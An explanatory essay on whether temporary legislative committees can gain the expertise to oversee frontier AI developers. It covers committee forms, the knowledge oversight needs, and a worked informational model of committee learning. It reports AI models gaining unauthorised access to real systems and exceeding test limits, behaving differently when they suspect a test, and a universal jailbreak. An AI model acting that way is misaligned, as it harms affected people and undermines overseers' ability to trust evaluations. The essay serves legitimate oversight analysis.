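# Can temporary legislative committees build enough expertise to oversee rapidly advancing AI?

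## What temporary and standing committees are

A legislative committee is a group of members who handle part of a parliament's or congress's work. Several hundred people cannot cross-examine a witness or redraft a clause together, so the chamber sends bills and questions to smaller groups, which report back before the full chamber votes. The US Congress divides its work among more than 200 committees and subcommittees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). They gather information, compare possible laws, amend bills and recommend them to the chamber, watch how government agencies perform, and investigate wrongdoing.

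Some parliaments divide this work among different committees. In the UK House of Commons, select committees run inquiries, publish reports and question ministers, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Separate committees go through the text of bills, and the House sets up each one for a particular bill and dissolves it afterwards. Companies take part in both kinds of work as witnesses, usually by invitation, though some committees can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents.

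Oversight means finding out what a company or agency is doing, judging it, and holding someone accountable for it. Legislatures usually assign oversight to standing committees, which have fixed subject areas and continue from one legislature to the next under chamber rules. A chamber can instead use a temporary committee, which it creates for a set task or period and which ends unless the chamber renews it.

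### How a temporary committee begins and ends

A chamber creates a temporary committee by passing a resolution that sets its subject, powers and membership, and often a date for its final report. The committee has only the powers that the resolution gives it. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for a 2024 Senate committee on AI require it to "inquire into and report on" the opportunities and impacts of the technology, and list specific topics. A committee with that mandate can hold hearings and make recommendations. Taking a bill through its stages is a separate power, which US select committees have only when the chamber grants it.

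Staffing tends to be thin. The Parliament of Australia lists ten staff for that Senate committee, which sat for about eight months, and several of them served for only part of that time. The committee secretary changed after two months, and two of the researchers arrived in late August, with the final report due in November. Committees can also bring in outside experts. UK committees may appoint specialist advisers, often academics, whom Parliament pays by the day.

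How long a committee lasts is decided differently in each chamber. In the House of Lords, according to the UK Parliament handbook on procedure, an "ad hoc" committee ceases to exist once it has done its task, while a "sessional" committee continues because the House reappoints it each session. The House of Commons has to choose a committee's lifespan at the outset. According to the Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, a Commons committee exists until the House abolishes it unless the House gives it a limited life, most commonly until the end of the current Parliament. The House tends to set a limit when the task looks finite or when it wants to try a committee out, as it first did with the Women and Equalities Committee.

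### Names that mislead

The labels that chambers give to committees are a poor guide to how long they last or what they can do.

| Form | Who creates it | How long it lasts | Can it send bills to the chamber? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | The chamber, in its rules | From one legislature to the next | Yes, within its subject | US House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Temporary committee (select, special or ad hoc) | The chamber, usually by resolution | For a set task or period | Sometimes | Australia's 2024 Senate committee on AI |
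| Permanent select committee | The chamber | Indefinitely | Sometimes | US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence |
| Joint committee | Both chambers together | Either temporary or permanent | Seldom, in the US | US Joint Committee on Printing |
| Party commission | The leaders of one party | As long as they want it | No | House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy |
| Informal task force | Party leaders, sometimes from both sides | As long as they want it | No | US House bipartisan task force on AI |

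"Select" is the most confusing term because its meaning varies by country. In the UK House of Commons, most select committees are permanent. The modern system dates from June 1979, when the government moved to appoint 12 select committees to examine the main departments. According to Norton's *Departmental Select Committees*, a standing order of the House created them, so they outlast each election even though their members serve for only one Parliament. They could send for people, papers and records, and appoint people with technical knowledge to explain complex matters. A British reader who hears of a "select committee on AI" may therefore picture a far more permanent body than an American or Australian reader does.

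American usage also has exceptions. The House intelligence committee is called a select committee, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it works in many ways like a standing committee, with six subcommittees. The Senate sometimes uses "special" instead of "select".

A joint committee has members from both chambers and can be permanent or temporary. The permanent joint committees of the US Congress mostly conduct studies or handle housekeeping tasks, but the temporary Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, in the 2011–2012 Congress, had the power to consider legislative proposals.

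Party commissions and informal task forces are not committees of the chamber. Their members can read, travel, meet experts and write a report, but they cannot compel anyone to answer or send a bill to the floor. In the US House, a bipartisan task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu ended with a report, which *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Leader Jeffries, 2024) presented as a guide for later legislation. A year later Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, launched a commission for Democrats only, complaining that Republicans had abandoned the task force. According to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025), the commission was meant to "develop policy expertise" together with the technology industry, other interested groups and the standing committees.

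The choice between temporary and standing committees is a practical one in December 2026. On 3 January 2027, Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress and gain the power to subpoena (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Some of them want a select committee on AI in the new Congress. Australia's parliament created a temporary joint committee on AI in August 2026.

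### The argument against temporary committees

The objection runs in four premises.

1. Overseeing a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, takes specialist knowledge.
2. A committee with a short life cannot acquire that knowledge, or its members will not bother to.
3. Whatever the members do learn disappears when the committee ends.
4. A committee without knowledge of its own depends on the companies it oversees.

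If all four hold, a legislature that relies on a temporary committee will get hearings and a report but very little oversight.

Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the South African parliamentary committee responsible for digital technology, told colleagues in May 2026 that parliaments cannot effectively regulate what they do not yet fully understand, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), a summary of a webinar for legislators. But it is unclear how much understanding they need. Judges decide medical negligence cases without being surgeons, though they need to understand enough to follow expert witnesses and notice when one is evasive. A capable committee might learn that much about AI in a few months, but it will take much longer if its members have to know what a company's safety tests leave out, and why.

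The claim about learning combines two problems with different remedies. One is a shortage of time and staff, which a chamber can fix with a longer mandate and a larger budget. The other is weak incentives to specialise, which extra money does not fix. Specialisation means that a committee puts time and effort into learning one subject on behalf of the whole chamber. The benefits come slowly, as bills on the subject keep arriving and colleagues come to defer to the members who know it. A member whose committee will end in a year has less to gain from difficult reading and may do better to use the time elsewhere.

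When a temporary committee ends, its reports and transcripts stay on the public record, and a later committee can inherit more than those. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Committee Resolution* of July 2025, the standing committee on the country's disability insurance scheme may use the evidence and records of an earlier temporary committee on the same subject. The knowledge that gets lost is harder to record, such as which official gives straight answers, which line of questioning a company dodged last time, and why the members rejected an option that looks attractive on paper. Retention, the share of a committee's knowledge that stays available to the legislature, therefore depends on members and staff as well as archives.

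Knowledge about AI also goes out of date, so what a committee has learned over the years is worth less than it would be in tax or farming. A standing committee that learned the field thoroughly in 2023 and then stopped would be a poor overseer in 2026. If permanence gives a committee an advantage in overseeing AI, it comes from the habit of keeping up with the field.

Any committee risks becoming dependent on AI companies, because developers hold most of the information about their own models. Industry also sees the hearings as a chance to influence policy. In *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by an Australian law firm, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) told business clients that the new joint committee offered "a fresh opportunity to shape the settings" for AI. But the same clients will also write to standing committees, so the risk counts against temporary committees in particular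 only if their members are less able to check what they hear. That depends on how much members learn and how much of that knowledge is lost.

How much the loss of expertise matters also depends on the committee's task. A committee set up to produce one statute can disband when it finishes, and losing its expertise then does little harm. The loss matters more when the task is overseeing companies that release new models several times a year, because that work is ongoing.

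Another objection holds even if all four premises are false. A temporary committee that learns a great deal, keeps good records and sees through corporate evasion may still lack agenda control, the power to decide which questions the legislature examines and which bills reach a vote. Standing committees have jurisdiction, meaning they are entitled to receive and report bills on their subjects. A temporary committee that can only inquire must rely on other people to act on its conclusions, and they may be busy or hostile. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the 2024 Senate committee in April 2026, some 17 months after the final report. Sangoni's committee in South Africa, by contrast, found gaps in existing law and intends to amend the statutes itself, starting with the Electronic Communications Act.

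A chamber can give a temporary committee the power to report bills, as the deficit committee in the US shows. But the chamber has to take that power from standing committees or have them share it, so their members would have to give something up.

### The case for temporary committees

Supporters of temporary committees first point to speed. A chamber can create one with a single resolution, without first rewriting its rules or settling which standing committees lose jurisdiction. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, applies this argument to automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It argues that the danger is time-sensitive, so a committee that can start soon is more useful than a better one that starts late. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat,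 made a related point in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, quoted in his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He wrote that Congress does not have to settle experts' disputes about timelines and probabilities before it responds. If the important decisions fall within the next two years, expertise that takes a decade to build will come too late. This is a serious reply to the premise about learning, because the alternative to a half-informed temporary committee may be a standing committee that has not yet begun.

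A standing committee also has to divide its time between AI and everything else in its portfolio. House Energy and Commerce has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorising committee in Congress (the committees that write the laws behind federal programmes), according to *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The committee's AI work has included hearings on the technology's energy needs and its uses in health care, which are reasonable topics but not closely related to what happens inside a frontier AI developer. Members of a committee on AI alone would return to the subject every time they met. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, in a letter released on 19 November (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), wanted a select committee to keep a "constant spotlight" on AI and complement the existing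 committees. A year of steady work by such a group could well teach its members more than five years of occasional hearings, though legislators generally keep their other duties and would never give AI their undivided attention.

AI also fits badly into the way legislatures divide subjects. In the Senate, for example, the Banking Committee handles export controls. Gallego's list of subjects for a select committee included national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy supply, and no standing committee covers all of those. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress commonly uses select committees for new issues that fall between committees or across several.

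Most Irish parliamentary committees mirror a government department, but the temporary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence covers AI across all departments. It has an initial mandate of two and a half years, has organised its inquiries by themes including education, justice and public services, and published an interim report in December 2025. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's summary, the arrangement has given legislators a "helicopter view" of AI across government and built expertise among them. This evidence is one deputy chair's account to fellow parliamentarians, so it deserves some caution. The early Irish conclusion, however, is that scrutiny of AI is ongoing work and that a permanent committee may suit it best in the long run. The breadth and focus seem to have come from having a committee devoted to AI, which a chamber could make standing from the first day. A temporary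 committee offers speed and the freedom to try something and drop it, which a standing committee cannot.

The last argument is that leaders can fill a new committee with members who already follow the subject, so the group may not start from nothing. Members may also keep some of the expertise they gain after the committee ends. Lieu helped lead the bipartisan task force and went on to co-chair the Democratic commission, where other Democrats from the task force also took key roles. Two senior Democrats on the relevant standing committees became co-chairs because of their positions, which connected the commission to the committees where members write bills. Knowledge did pass from one temporary group to the next, but only within one party, since the Republicans who had learned alongside Lieu had no seat on the commission.

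## How much a committee must know to oversee a frontier AI developer

How much expertise a committee needs depends on the task. Drafting a request for documents, for example, takes different skills from judging whether a safety test was sound. A workable standard is that a committee knows enough for a task if someone working for it would notice a wrong or incomplete answer and at least one member understands the problem well enough to press it in public. Staff and advisers can spot the problem, but a member has to press it because members ask the questions and cast the votes.

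A committee needs three kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge covers how AI models work and how companies test them. Legal knowledge covers what a committee may demand, what existing law requires and what a draft clause would do in practice. Investigative knowledge is the practical skill of guessing who inside a company would have written something down, comparing two accounts of the same event, and getting a witness to commit to a statement that somebody can check later.

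| Task | Knowledge it mainly takes | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which documents to ask for | Investigative and legal | Staff investigator, committee lawyer |
| Reading a safety report | Technical vocabulary, basic statistics | Staff, or a member with time |
| Noticing what nobody tested | Technical, at a specialist's level | Outside adviser, government testers |
| Questioning executives | Investigative, with enough technical knowledge to follow up | Members, with an adviser beside them |
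| Judging a proposed rule | Legal and technical together | Legislative drafters and advisers; members decide how much risk to accept |
| Checking whether promises were kept | Investigative, with good records | Staff who stay |

### The tasks in order

A staff member who has never trained a model can write a good first request for documents, because developers publish enough to show which records must exist. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out how dangerous the company thinks its own models are. Its contents list includes sections on what Anthropic redacted, how it treats unreleased models and how it reviews a model before staff start using it. A committee can ask for the unredacted text, the list of unreleased models and the minutes of the reviews. Its lawyer has to know whether the committee can compel the company to produce them and what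 confidentiality it can offer in return.

Asking for records can reveal problems that nobody suspected, because a company may find them while preparing the records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. When a company reports how many incidents it found, a committee should therefore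 ask how it searched.

Reading a safety report takes some technical vocabulary, but much of the skill is in reading past the summary and looking up what the labels mean. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. The summary had rated the alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low", while the body rated it "very low". OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing its Astra model, the company wrote that it could not rule out that level. A reader could mistake this for a statement that Astra was below the level, when it left the question open.

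Noticing what nobody tested is harder, because the reader has to know what should have been tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes such a case. With six hours of expert effort, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that defeats the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Someone who read only OpenAI's account would have thought the problem was solved. Noticing the gap requires knowing how testers normally work, and few legislatures employ anyone who does. AISI, which was set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, so a committee does better to call AISI's staff as witnesses than to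 try to build the same expertise itself.

Executives usually arrive with a rehearsed answer to the obvious question, so a lot depends on the follow-up. A member who has only a written list of questions will move on to the next one. An adviser can pass a note, and a lawyer can point out when a witness has answered a narrower question than the one asked, but the member still has to understand why the note matters.

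To judge a proposed rule, a committee must ask whether lawyers could enforce it and whether it depends on a technical fact that will soon change. A law requiring extra safeguards for any model that can beat a named test would quickly become outdated. Requiring developers to give outside testers the version they intend to release would have dealt with the GPT-5.5 problem and would not depend on any level of capability. The committee would still need a technical adviser to help define "the version", because developers keep changing models after launch.

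Checking whether a developer has kept its promises takes the least technical knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company had made after the summer's incidents and its plan to work with METR on an independent review. Six months later, a clerk with a dated list of promises could ask what METR had been allowed to see and what Anthropic had done about the findings. A temporary committee may have disbanded by then. A promise made to Australia's 2024 Senate committee at a late hearing, for example, would have fallen due after the committee had disbanded.

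### Talking to specialists without being one

A good questioner needs what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call "interactional expertise". In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they define it as fluency in the language of a specialist field, including its unwritten understandings, which a person can have without having done the work. People who do the work have "contributory expertise".

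The idea came partly from Collins's fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO project, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to about the required level, so the rest was engineering. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration planned for the full-sized machines. Barish said it had not, and agreed that some noise might depend on the configuration, though he expected that hard work would remove it. With GPT-5.5, AISI ran into the same kind of gap between what had been tested and what would be run. A legislator could learn to ask about such gaps without any mathematics.

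Collins spent nearly ten years among the physicists before he passed a test in which judges compared written answers and tried to spot the impostor, and the organisers had excluded mathematical questions. Collins and Evans say that more ordinary fieldworkers spend a year or two. They consider conversation with practitioners essential and reject the idea that classroom teaching can replace it. They also suspect that fluency fades without regular contact, though they say this needs testing. A series of hearings and briefings falls well short of this kind of contact. Clear briefings can also leave listeners feeling that they understand a subject when they do not.

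A chamber can avoid much of the delay by hiring people who have tested AI models for a living. They already know the field's terms, and one of them on the committee's staff could be useful in the first week. The harder part is telling good advisers and critics from bad ones. Collins and Evans give the example of a 1996 paper by the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have found a link between his early gravitational-wave sightings and bursts of gamma rays. It looked like a proper scientific paper, but physicists ignored it, and outsiders who knew only the published literature could not have known that. A committee reading commentary on AI companies faces the same difficulty, so it needs somebody who knows how people in the field rate the work.

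Whether interactional expertise is enough depends on how the questioner wants to use it. Collins did not think his fluency entitled him to overrule Barish on noise, but he imagined an exception in which gravitational waves turned out to cause cancer near power lines and the physics became a public matter. Collins and Evans think questioners in such a case should not expect the physicists to change their findings, but might get them to present their uncertainty differently, since a doubt too small to justify more research could still justify caution if lives were at stake. Legislators are in a similar position with AI. They can insist that the company state its doubts in a form that suits a public decision, without having to decide for themselves whether a model is safe. Members need no technical credentials to decide how much risk to accept, because that is a political question.

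A critic in American Scientist objects that Collins and Evans's scheme works when a problem clearly belongs to one specialty and less well when several compete. The critic's example is a lawsuit against the drug company Merrell Dow, in which judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the statistical pooling of studies. Frontier AI looks more like the lawsuit, because a risk rating can depend on security engineering, statistics and methods for reading a model's internal states, and someone fluent in one of these may not understand another. That is a reason for a committee to have several advisers and to let members hear them disagree.

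### What to ask when a company rates a risk as "low"

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new versions of its most capable models on 9 November. Anthropic rated the risk that Mythos 5.2 would act unsafely in high-stakes settings as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post about the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this part of the card as an update "as a delta", meaning that it lists changes from an earlier assessment. To question Anthropic about the rating, a committee would therefore need the earlier documents too, above all the August risk report, where Anthropic laid out its argument as eight numbered claims.

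1. **Low risk of what?** The August report treats misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend) separately from other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Each needs its own rating.
2. **What has changed since the last rating?** Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" in June. By September Anthropic had moved it to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the security-test incidents. What evidence would move it up again, and what would bring it back down?
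3. **How independent are the strands of evidence?** One claim in the August report is that severe hidden misalignment, present in everything the model does, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims stand behind it, and the strongest of them reach only "unlikely".
4. **How does the model behave when it suspects a test?** If it behaves better, the test results flatter it.
5. **Who outside the company tested it, and which version did they have?** What did they ask for and not get?
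6. **What did you redact, who reviewed the assessment, and did anyone object?** The August report contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Which people had the power to stop the release?
7. **Which safeguards have to work for the rating to hold?** The argument depends partly on monitoring how staff use the models. How often has the monitoring missed something?
8. **What would make you withdraw the model?**

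Most of these questions need no knowledge of machine learning, but the third requires some understanding of probability. Suppose that each of four checks would miss a hidden fault one time in four. If the checks are independent, all four miss it about once in 256 cases. If they share a blind spot, the chance stays near one in four even if the company adds more checks. A model's ability to recognise tests could create such a blind spot, so the answer to the fourth question affects the answer to the third.

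On that fourth question, cheema (2026) examined the Mythos 5.2 system card three days after the release in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states to score transcripts of its behavioural audits for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and acting on that belief. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored six or more out of ten, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, for better or worse. The August report had already listed among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. A committee could have taken the question straight from the post, but it would need an adviser who had worked on such audits to judge the answer.

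The fifth question also has a precedent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. AISI was an outside tester using its own set-up, and its tests produced evidence about the model's conduct that bore directly on the risk rating. A committee that asked only about the company's own tests would have missed that evidence.

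### What goes out of date

Knowledge of what AI models can do goes out of date quickly. AISI's security tests provide unusually well-dated evidence of this. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second range that no model had finished before.

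AISI went on to build harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and it took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had beaten it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the count as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A legislator who learned in April that the best model could sometimes get through a poorly defended network would have been badly out of date by December.

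Estimates of the speed of progress also became outdated. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, task length would grow a little more than threefold during an eight-month inquiry like the Australian Senate's, and more than eightyfold over the two and a half years of the Irish committee's first mandate. These calculations are only illustrations, because AISI does not present its trend as a forecast and the figures cover only one skill. AISI's tests were also becoming too easy. It limited how much text each model could process per task, and without that limit the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a task length.

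A committee's knowledge of how companies and testers work stays useful for longer. Testers commonly switch off a model's safeguards for security evaluations, so "were the safeguards on?" was a good question in April and still is. It also remains useful to ask how much computing power the model had, which version the testers used and who chose the test. These questions matter because, according to AISI's own figures, a newer version of one model doubled the success rate on The Last Ones.

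Procedures change too, but more slowly than test results, and the changes are documented. Anthropic's August report lists revisions since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, along with new arrangements for redaction and review. Staff can log such changes, and a new member can read the log in an afternoon. Any committee needs a new briefing on test results before each hearing. A standing committee's main advantage is having people who have watched a company revise its rules several times and can tell a routine change from one that makes the rules easier to meet.

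### Police patrols and fire alarms

How much a committee must know in advance also depends on how it learns of problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two methods of congressional oversight of government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators go looking for trouble. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this approach as costly and list its activities as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that what looks like neglect may be a sensible use of time.

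A committee that patrols for problems needs standing knowledge, because it must recognise what is out of place without being told where to look. It needs to know less when it responds to an alarm, since someone else has already found the problem. When AISI reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of its test, a committee could have spent a fortnight learning about that incident and held a useful hearing. A temporary committee is quite capable of doing that while it exists.

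Alarms have limits in this field, however, because they depend on people outside the company noticing a problem, and much of the evidence is inside. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January and came to light in August, when staff were assembling records for outsiders, which is closer to the result of a patrol. Congress can also write complaint procedures into the rules of an agency it created, but a private developer has no such duties until a legislature passes a law. A temporary committee could recommend a law that requires developers to report incidents, for instance, or protects employees who speak up, but somebody would have to handle the reports after the committee ended.

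Even established committees do not always respond to alarms. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew far less about individual legislators' decisions to step in than about the procedures that prompt them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, and often do so when responding to an alarm. If so, a dull but serious warning may attract less attention than a vivid one. When committees do hold oversight hearings, Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that the hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide them. The effect on AI companies may be weaker because, unlike agencies, they do not rely on Congress for their budgets and legal authority.

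Scholars also disagree about whether overseers can learn enough from people who know more than they do. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) rejected the assumptions that experts will always mislead legislators and that oversight will always correct them. They modeled the conditions under which legislators can adapt to experts' greater knowledge. For a committee on AI, one practical condition is being able to tell false alarms from real ones. Outside readers published long, detailed criticisms of the Mythos 5.2 system card within three days of the model's release, and more follow every major release. Sorting these criticisms takes someone who knows which critics have been right before.

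## Why legislatures specialise, and whether a short-lived committee will

Most legislators have little reason to spend the time it takes to tell real warnings from false ones, because colleagues who did none of the reading benefit equally from the better-informed law. The best-known explanation of why committees specialise anyway is the informational theory, developed by two researchers in the 1980s.

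The US House of Representatives decides its own rules, yet its majorities have often accepted procedures that stop them from amending the bills committees send them. In each year from 1877 to 1879, for example, the House passed major bills under motions that restricted amendments and allowed no debate. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argue that a committee has little reason to do careful work if the chamber can rewrite its bills at will. Protecting the bills gives the committee a reason, and the chamber accepts some loss of control in return for better-informed laws.

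They also saw a danger in expertise. Richard Fenno's study of the House Appropriations Committee had described subcommittee chairmen with a "vast storehouse of information" and a reputation they could use on the floor. A chamber that suspects its experts of steering it will discount their advice, and the experts, expecting this, will stop learning.

### The model

The model has two players, a chamber and a committee, and treats each as a single person. The chamber chooses a policy, p. The outcome, x, also depends on something that nobody knows at the start, the state of the world, ω (omega):

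x = p + ω

The chamber wants the outcome x to be zero, while the committee wants it to be c, a number somewhat above zero that measures the committee's bias. For both, missing the target by twice as much is four times as bad. The chamber's payoff is therefore −x², and the committee's is −(x − c)², minus k if it decides to learn what ω is.

*Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, by Hirsch and Shotts, gives a Cold War example in which Congress has to set a defence budget without knowing how strong the Soviet Union is. Doves want parity and hawks want a wide margin of superiority. Either group could work out the budget it wants if it knew Soviet strength. A hawkish committee that learned the true figure would be tempted to exaggerate it. Deciding how strict AI security rules should be is a comparable problem when nobody outside a company knows what its next model can do.

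The players move in this order:

1. The chamber chooses a rule. Under an open rule it can change the committee's bill however it likes. Under a closed rule it must accept the bill as written or keep the existing policy, the status quo.
2. The committee decides whether to pay k and learn ω. The chamber sees whether it paid, but not what it found out.
3. The committee reports a bill.
4. The chamber infers what it can from the bill and chooses a policy.

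### What learning is worth under an open rule

Suppose ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the committee's bias is 0.1. If the committee learns nothing, the chamber's best guess is that ω is 0.5, so it sets p at −0.5. The outcome x then falls between −0.5 and 0.5, and the chamber's average loss (the average of x²) is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

Now suppose the committee learns ω. If the chamber believed any exact figure the committee reported, the committee would report a figure 0.1 too low and get its favourite outcome. The chamber knows this, so it cannot trust an exact figure. It can trust a rougher message, because a committee with a small bias would not want to mislead it by a large amount. With a bias of 0.1, the committee can credibly tell the chamber whether ω is below or above 0.7.

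If the committee reports "below", the chamber assumes an average ω of 0.35 and sets p at −0.35. If it reports "above", the chamber sets p at −0.85. The dividing line is 0.7 because a committee that found ω to be exactly 0.7 would not care which message it sent. "Below" would lead to an outcome of 0.35 and "above" to −0.15, and both are 0.25 away from the 0.1 that the committee wants. It prefers to send "below" at any lower value of ω and "above" at any higher value, so its messages are honest.

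The chamber now faces a smaller range of uncertainty, 0.7 wide with probability 0.7 and 0.3 wide with probability 0.3. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or about 0.0308. Learning has therefore cut the loss by 0.0525, and the committee's own loss falls by the same amount before it pays for the learning. **The committee learns only if the cost is below about 0.0525.**

In general, the committee can convey N categories, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)c is less than 1. The highest cost it will pay is

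(1/12)(1 − 1/N²) − c²(N² − 1)/3

With N = 2 and c = 0.1, that comes to 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.0525. Three categories would be credible only if the bias were below about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the chamber cannot believe anything the committee tells it, so under an open rule the committee gains nothing from learning.

The chamber and the committee each gain 0.0525 from the committee's learning, but only the committee does the work. If that work is equivalent to a loss of 0.08, the committee will not do it, even though the combined gain of 0.105 would make it worthwhile for the legislature as a whole.

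A closed rule changes the committee's calculation. With the same bias and a status quo of −0.5, the policy an uninformed chamber would have picked, the result depends on ω. When ω is below 0.2 or above 0.6, the status quo would work out badly enough for the chamber to accept a bill that gives the committee exactly what it wants. Between 0.2 and 0.4 the committee offers a compromise, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the status quo stands.

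| Situation | Chamber's average loss | Highest cost the committee will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Committee does not learn | 0.0833 | – |
| Committee learns, open rule | 0.0308 | 0.0525 |
| Committee learns, closed rule | 0.0153 | 0.088 |

The chamber does better under the closed rule because the committee's bills reveal much more of what the committee knows, even though outcomes average 0.1 above what the chamber wants. Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that a chamber gains by restricting its own amendments as long as the committee's views are not extremely far from its own and learning is not prohibitively difficult.

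### One year against six

Their committee makes only one decision. The calculation below extends the model to committees that last different lengths of time. It is an illustration and does not appear in their paper. A committee puts in the effort to learn once, at the start, and then faces one open-rule decision a year, with a new unknown each time. It gives later years the same weight as the first. In one version, its knowledge keeps its full value. In the other, the knowledge loses half its value each year as the technology changes.

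| Yearly decisions | Value of learning if knowledge lasts | Value if knowledge halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| 3 | 0.1575 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.315 | 0.103 |
| No end date | No limit | 0.105 |

If the cost of learning is 0.08, a committee with six decisions to make learns whether or not its knowledge lasts, while a committee with one decision does not learn. At a cost of 0.15, the committee with six decisions learns only if its knowledge lasts. The standing committee's advantage over a one-year committee is sixfold when knowledge lasts (middle column) and about twofold when it fades (right column), so rapid change weakens the standing committee's incentive to learn as well. If knowledge lost three quarters of its value each year, even a committee with no end date would value learning at only 0.07, and neither kind of committee would learn at a cost of 0.08.

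The right-hand column also rises steeply at first and then flattens. A committee with three decisions gets almost nine tenths of the value of one with six. The Irish committee's first mandate of two and a half years would put it close to the three-decision row. If knowledge of AI fades this fast, extending a committee from one year to three improves its incentives far more than going from three years to permanent.

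But knowledge of how companies run their tests goes out of date more slowly than the test results do. It belongs nearer the middle column, and a standing committee has more reason than a temporary one to learn it.

The table assumes that a committee learns once and then stops. Suppose instead that it can bring its knowledge fully up to date each year at a cost of 0.02. Six decisions are then worth 0.315, less 0.10 for five updates, which leaves 0.215, enough to justify an initial cost of 0.15. A standing committee recovers most of its advantage when updating costs much less than learning from scratch, which is plausible for a committee with stable staff. A one-year committee ends before it can benefit from those lower costs.

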